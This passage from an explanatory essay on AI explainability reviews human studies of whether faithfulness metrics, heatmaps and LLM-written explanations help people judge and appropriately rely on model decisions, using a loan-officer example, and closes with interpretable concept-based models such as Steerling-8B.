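Suppose the officer starts out wrong on 20 applications that the model gets right, and switches on 15 of them, so the relative AI reliance is 0.75. The officer also starts out right on 10 applications that the model gets wrong, and keeps the correct decision on 4 of them, so the relative self-reliance is 0.4. An explanation that only made the model more persuasive would raise the relative AI reliance and lower the relative self-reliance.

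### From a good score to a good decision

Treating a high faithfulness score as a guide to when to trust a model takes four steps:

1. The score shows that the explanation is faithful to the model.
2. The officer understands the explanation.
3. Understanding it reveals whether the model is sound.
4. The officer relies on the model accordingly.

The step from score to faithfulness is doubtful because faithfulness metrics often conflict. In *DocXEval*, infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with any of the other metrics, although several others, including faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate, ranked explanation methods similarly. Even if the officer's explanation is faithful, the other three steps depend on people, so only studies with people can test them.

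### Whether people understand the explanation

In the best-known early test, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and treated understanding as the ability to predict what a model will do. Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images, and did this three times. Some saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test, so a heatmap couldn't give the answer away.

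The researchers divided the accuracy of people who had studied with heatmaps by the accuracy of people who hadn't. A value above 1 means the heatmaps helped.

| Task | Best of six methods | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a classifier that relies on the background | Grad-CAM | 1.34 |
| Two families of leaves that are hard for non-experts to tell apart | Saliency and SmoothGrad | 1.13 |
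| Kit fox or red fox, from ImageNet | Saliency | 1.00 |

Three methods clearly helped on huskies and wolves, and three on leaves, but no method helped on foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect this is because a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not which features of those parts mattered. If the heatmap highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, people still don't know which ear shape means "kit fox". In support of this, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

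Faithfulness did not explain the pattern. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods were among the best on the deletion metric. The paper's conclusion that no faithfulness metric predicts usefulness is too broad, because its main analysis tests only deletion, on six methods. The methods' heatmaps also looked different, which could have affected how well people understood them.

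Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided that last problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by simulating both the data and the classifier, so they knew which part of each input determined the answer. The inputs were line charts, so participants couldn't rely on everyday knowledge. Each of 200 participants saw highlighting that overlapped the correct region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. They had 20 practice rounds with feedback, then used the highlighting to predict the classifier's answers to 20 more charts.

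People predicted less accurately when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct. But they did no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Badly wrong explanations therefore make people's predictions worse, but a small improvement in correctness may make no difference. A toolkit's score is probably linked even more weakly to understanding, because a metric can only estimate correctness, whereas the researchers set it exactly.

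Even when the highlighting was fully correct, only some participants predicted well above chance. Some who predicted well still described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier had used. People's ratings of the explanations correlated with their performance only when the explanations were fully correct. The officer therefore can't treat a feeling of understanding as a sign that the explanation is right.

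Metrics don't reliably predict people's ratings either. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026), 167 people rated 85 counterfactual explanations about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease on qualities such as plausibility and satisfaction. Only one of seven common metrics correlated with the combined rating across all the explanations, at 0.31. That metric compares how close the altered input is to real examples of its new class with how close it is to real examples of other classes. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in size.

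Some of those weak averages combine stronger correlations that have opposite signs in different datasets. Diversity, which measures how independent the changed features are of one another, correlated negatively with satisfaction for mushrooms and positively for obesity. Combining metrics didn't help much, and the best combination in the heart disease data explained about a third of the variation in satisfaction. With at most 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large correlations in each, so it may have missed weaker ones, but a metric that could substitute for human judgement should have shown a large correlation.

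### Whether understanding reveals the model's mistakes

A user who understands what a model did may still not know whether it was right. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, another study from 2021, tested whether people could tell. About 320 people saw a photograph with the classifier's label and confidence, and had to say whether the label was correct. Some also saw a heatmap. The study compared their judgments with those of an automatic rule that accepted any label above a certain confidence.

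On everyday ImageNet photographs, the automatic rule was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the classifier's confidence reached 84.8%, and the best heatmap group reached 88.8%. But one of the heatmaps came from a program that highlights the most noticeable object in a picture without using the classifier, and people who used it also beat the automatic rule by at least six points. Heatmaps may therefore have helped by directing attention to the object rather than by revealing anything about the classifier.

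On dog breeds, the automatic rule scored 81.1%, and every group with heatmaps did worse. Most participants weren't dog experts, so they couldn't tell from a heatmap of a dog's face whether the model had the right breed. The loan officer likewise needs to know about lending to judge whether the model should have used the postcode.

The researchers also checked whether heatmaps with better localisation scores led to better human decisions. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM's intersection over union on ImageNet, and on dogs the correlations were close to zero. Localisation scores measure plausibility, so these correlations don't show whether faithfulness metrics predict better decisions. The comparison also used only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, so it doesn't show whether heatmaps with better scores help people catch the classifier's mistakes.

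### Whether people rely on the model accordingly

More recent experiments often use explanations written by language models. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The explanations made no significant difference to people's accuracy. People followed GPT-4o's prediction more often when they had an explanation, whether the prediction was right or wrong.

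*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with 308 people who answered difficult factual questions. Each participant received four correct and four incorrect answers from a chatbot, with or without an explanation and links to sources. The last column averages people's accuracy over the correct and incorrect answers.

| Shown with the answer | Followed correct answers | Followed wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
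|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People followed wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both correct and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with correct answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source.

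The content of an explanation mattered too. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. An explanation can therefore expose a mistake if the reader can see the flaw. But Kim and colleagues didn't assign the contradictions at random, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

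These written explanations argue for an answer and may not describe how the model reached it. The evidence on feature attributions is also discouraging. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and list explanations based on features or on examples as having no effect. Cognitive forcing, which makes people think about the problem before they accept the model's advice, had a positive effect. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so experienced loan officers might respond differently.

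### When better results don't mean better judgement

Some experiments report that explanations improve appropriate reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised it by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. The paper warns against treating the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell the two apart.

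A lending example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose explanations lead officers to follow 80% of the model's advice instead of 70%, whether or not the advice is right. The table gives the number of correct decisions on 100 applications.

| | Model right on 80 | Model right on 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Officers follow 70% of its advice | 56 + 6 = 62 | 28 + 18 = 46 |
| Officers follow 80% of its advice | 64 + 4 = 68 | 32 + 12 = 44 |

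The first number in each sum is how many times the officers followed correct advice, and the second is how many times they rejected wrong advice. With the better model, officers make six more correct decisions, although they are no better at spotting its mistakes. With the worse model, the same explanations lead to two fewer correct decisions.

This is also why more trust is not a success in itself. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust. They call this moderate in the abstract, but it is weak by the scale they use in the paper, and it corresponds to only about 4% of the variation in trust. The results differed considerably between studies. Even a correlation of 0.9 would not show that explanations help, because people might be trusting bad models more.

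A lender could raise its officers' trust by showing them only explanations that leave out the postcode. Atf and Lewis mention the term "trust enforcement" for this selective presentation, as opposed to "trust empowerment", which gives people all the relevant information and lets them decide. They advise designers to make a system trustworthy, even if users don't trust it straight away.

### Explanations compared with evidence

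If people need outside information to judge a model's answer, it may help to give them that information directly. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 people who checked factual claims. For each claim, participants saw the model's verdict and its certainty, and could open two documents the model had used. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, a second saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

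The type of explanation made no significant difference to trust or to how often people used the verdict. Across all groups, participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones. They reported relying on the documents in 68% of their decisions, more often than on anything else. People without an explanation were more likely to open all the documents (83%, against 55% and 57% in the other groups), so an explanation may sometimes replace checking.

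Everyone in this experiment had the documents, so it can't show how people would have done without them. Kim and colleagues varied whether people had sources, so their results are better evidence that sources help. Together, the two experiments suggest that the officer would benefit more from seeing A's payment record and the default rates of similar borrowers than from another attribution chart.

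Warren and colleagues also report how trust relates to reliance, but their figures are hard to reconcile. Across all participants, people with more trust used the model's verdict more often (a correlation of 0.43), yet the correlation was negative within each of the three groups. This can happen if the groups differ greatly in both trust and reliance, but the researchers found no such differences. The experiment is therefore poor evidence on whether trust goes with more reliance or less.

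### What explanations can catch

Explanations can still help, and they have worked best at exposing models that rely on the wrong thing. The students who saw LIME's heatmaps of the snow classifier were much more likely to notice the background, and Colin and colleagues confirmed the effect with a stricter test. It used equal numbers of images that the classifier got right and wrong, so participants couldn't succeed just by recognising the animal. By the last round, people who had studied with Grad-CAM predicted 84.1% of the classifier's answers, compared with 62.9% for people without heatmaps.

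The conditions were favourable, though, because the classifier had one crude fault that was visible in a heatmap, and everyone knows that snow is irrelevant to whether an animal is a dog or a wolf. An officer who sees a postcode in the loan model's explanation can likewise recognise a possible problem, but a fault in how a model uses the shape of an ear is much harder to see.

Metrics can also help by ruling out bad explanations. Baer and colleagues found that seriously incorrect explanations made people worse at predicting a model's behaviour, so discarding them helps. Colin and colleagues tested a heatmap that ignored the classifier, and people who studied with it did slightly worse on two of the three tasks than people with no heatmap. A randomisation check would catch a heatmap like that. But the metric must be able to tell methods apart, and in *DocXEval* infidelity and monotonicity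 mostly couldn't.

A high score may then be a reason to believe the explanation, but not to trust the model. If the lender's policy forbids refusing people because of their postcode, the officer should believe the explanation of B's denial and override the model.

### Testing the model's behaviour

The officer could also skip the explanation and test the model. Resubmitting B's application without the postcode flag would show whether the flag changed the decision. The lender can check how accurately the model predicts defaults by comparing its past predictions with whether those borrowers defaulted. Neither test requires a faithfulness metric, and the second provides evidence about soundness that no explanation of the model contains.

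Testing has a weakness too, because someone must know what to test. The officer could try every possible input to the loan model, but that isn't practical for a model with many features. Testing the flag alone would also miss the problem in A's case, because the missed payments hide it.

Explanations can suggest what to test. If a heatmap highlights snow, an engineer can try photographs of huskies on snow and wolves on grass. If the classifier's answers depend on the background, the engineer has found the fault, whether or not the heatmap had a good score. This is probably the safest use of a post-hoc explanation, since a misleading one would waste some time but the engineer's conclusion would still rest on the test.

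### Building models that people can read

A more radical alternative is to avoid post-hoc explanations altogether. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues, whom Atf and Lewis quote, recommend models that are interpretable in themselves. In their view, these models may cause distrust rather than trust, and "simply allow users to discern whether to trust them".

If the lender gives its officers the loan model's formula, they don't need a metric to check whether an explanation matches the model, because they are reading the model itself. But they still have to understand the formula, know enough about lending to judge it, and act on that judgement. Colin and colleagues point out that a list of all a classifier's parameters would be a completely faithful explanation that nobody could use.

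The usual objection is that readable models perform worse. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, challenge this for language models. They argue that post-hoc methods are unreliable because ordinary training never requires a model to have parts that an explanation could correctly describe. They built their model, Steerling-8B, with a layer of concepts between the main network and its output. They drew these from a library of more than 33,000 concepts with names and descriptions, ranging from broad topics to matters of style such as sarcasm. The score for each possible next word is a sum:

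Score for a word = contribution of concept 1 + contribution of concept 2 + … + remainder

If a lender used such a model, the score for "deny" might be 3, with 1.5 from a concept called "missed payments", 0.9 from "neighbourhood" and 0.6 from the remainder. The named concepts would account for 80% of the score. The breakdown is exact because the model computes the score by adding these numbers. A developer can also weaken a concept directly and see what the model then writes.

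Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. In experiments across a thousandfold range of computing power, adding concepts reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale.

Madsen and colleagues' guarantee covers particular questions, such as how much each concept contributed to a word. They don't claim that people can understand the whole model, and part of every score can remain in the unnamed remainder. A concept's name can also be incomplete, as in their example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The breakdown would still correctly predict what happens when someone changes that concept, but its readers would misunderstand what they were changing. Similarly, a lender's model could have a concept called "financial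 stability" that includes the applicant's postcode, and an officer who read the exact breakdown of B's score would see no reason to object.
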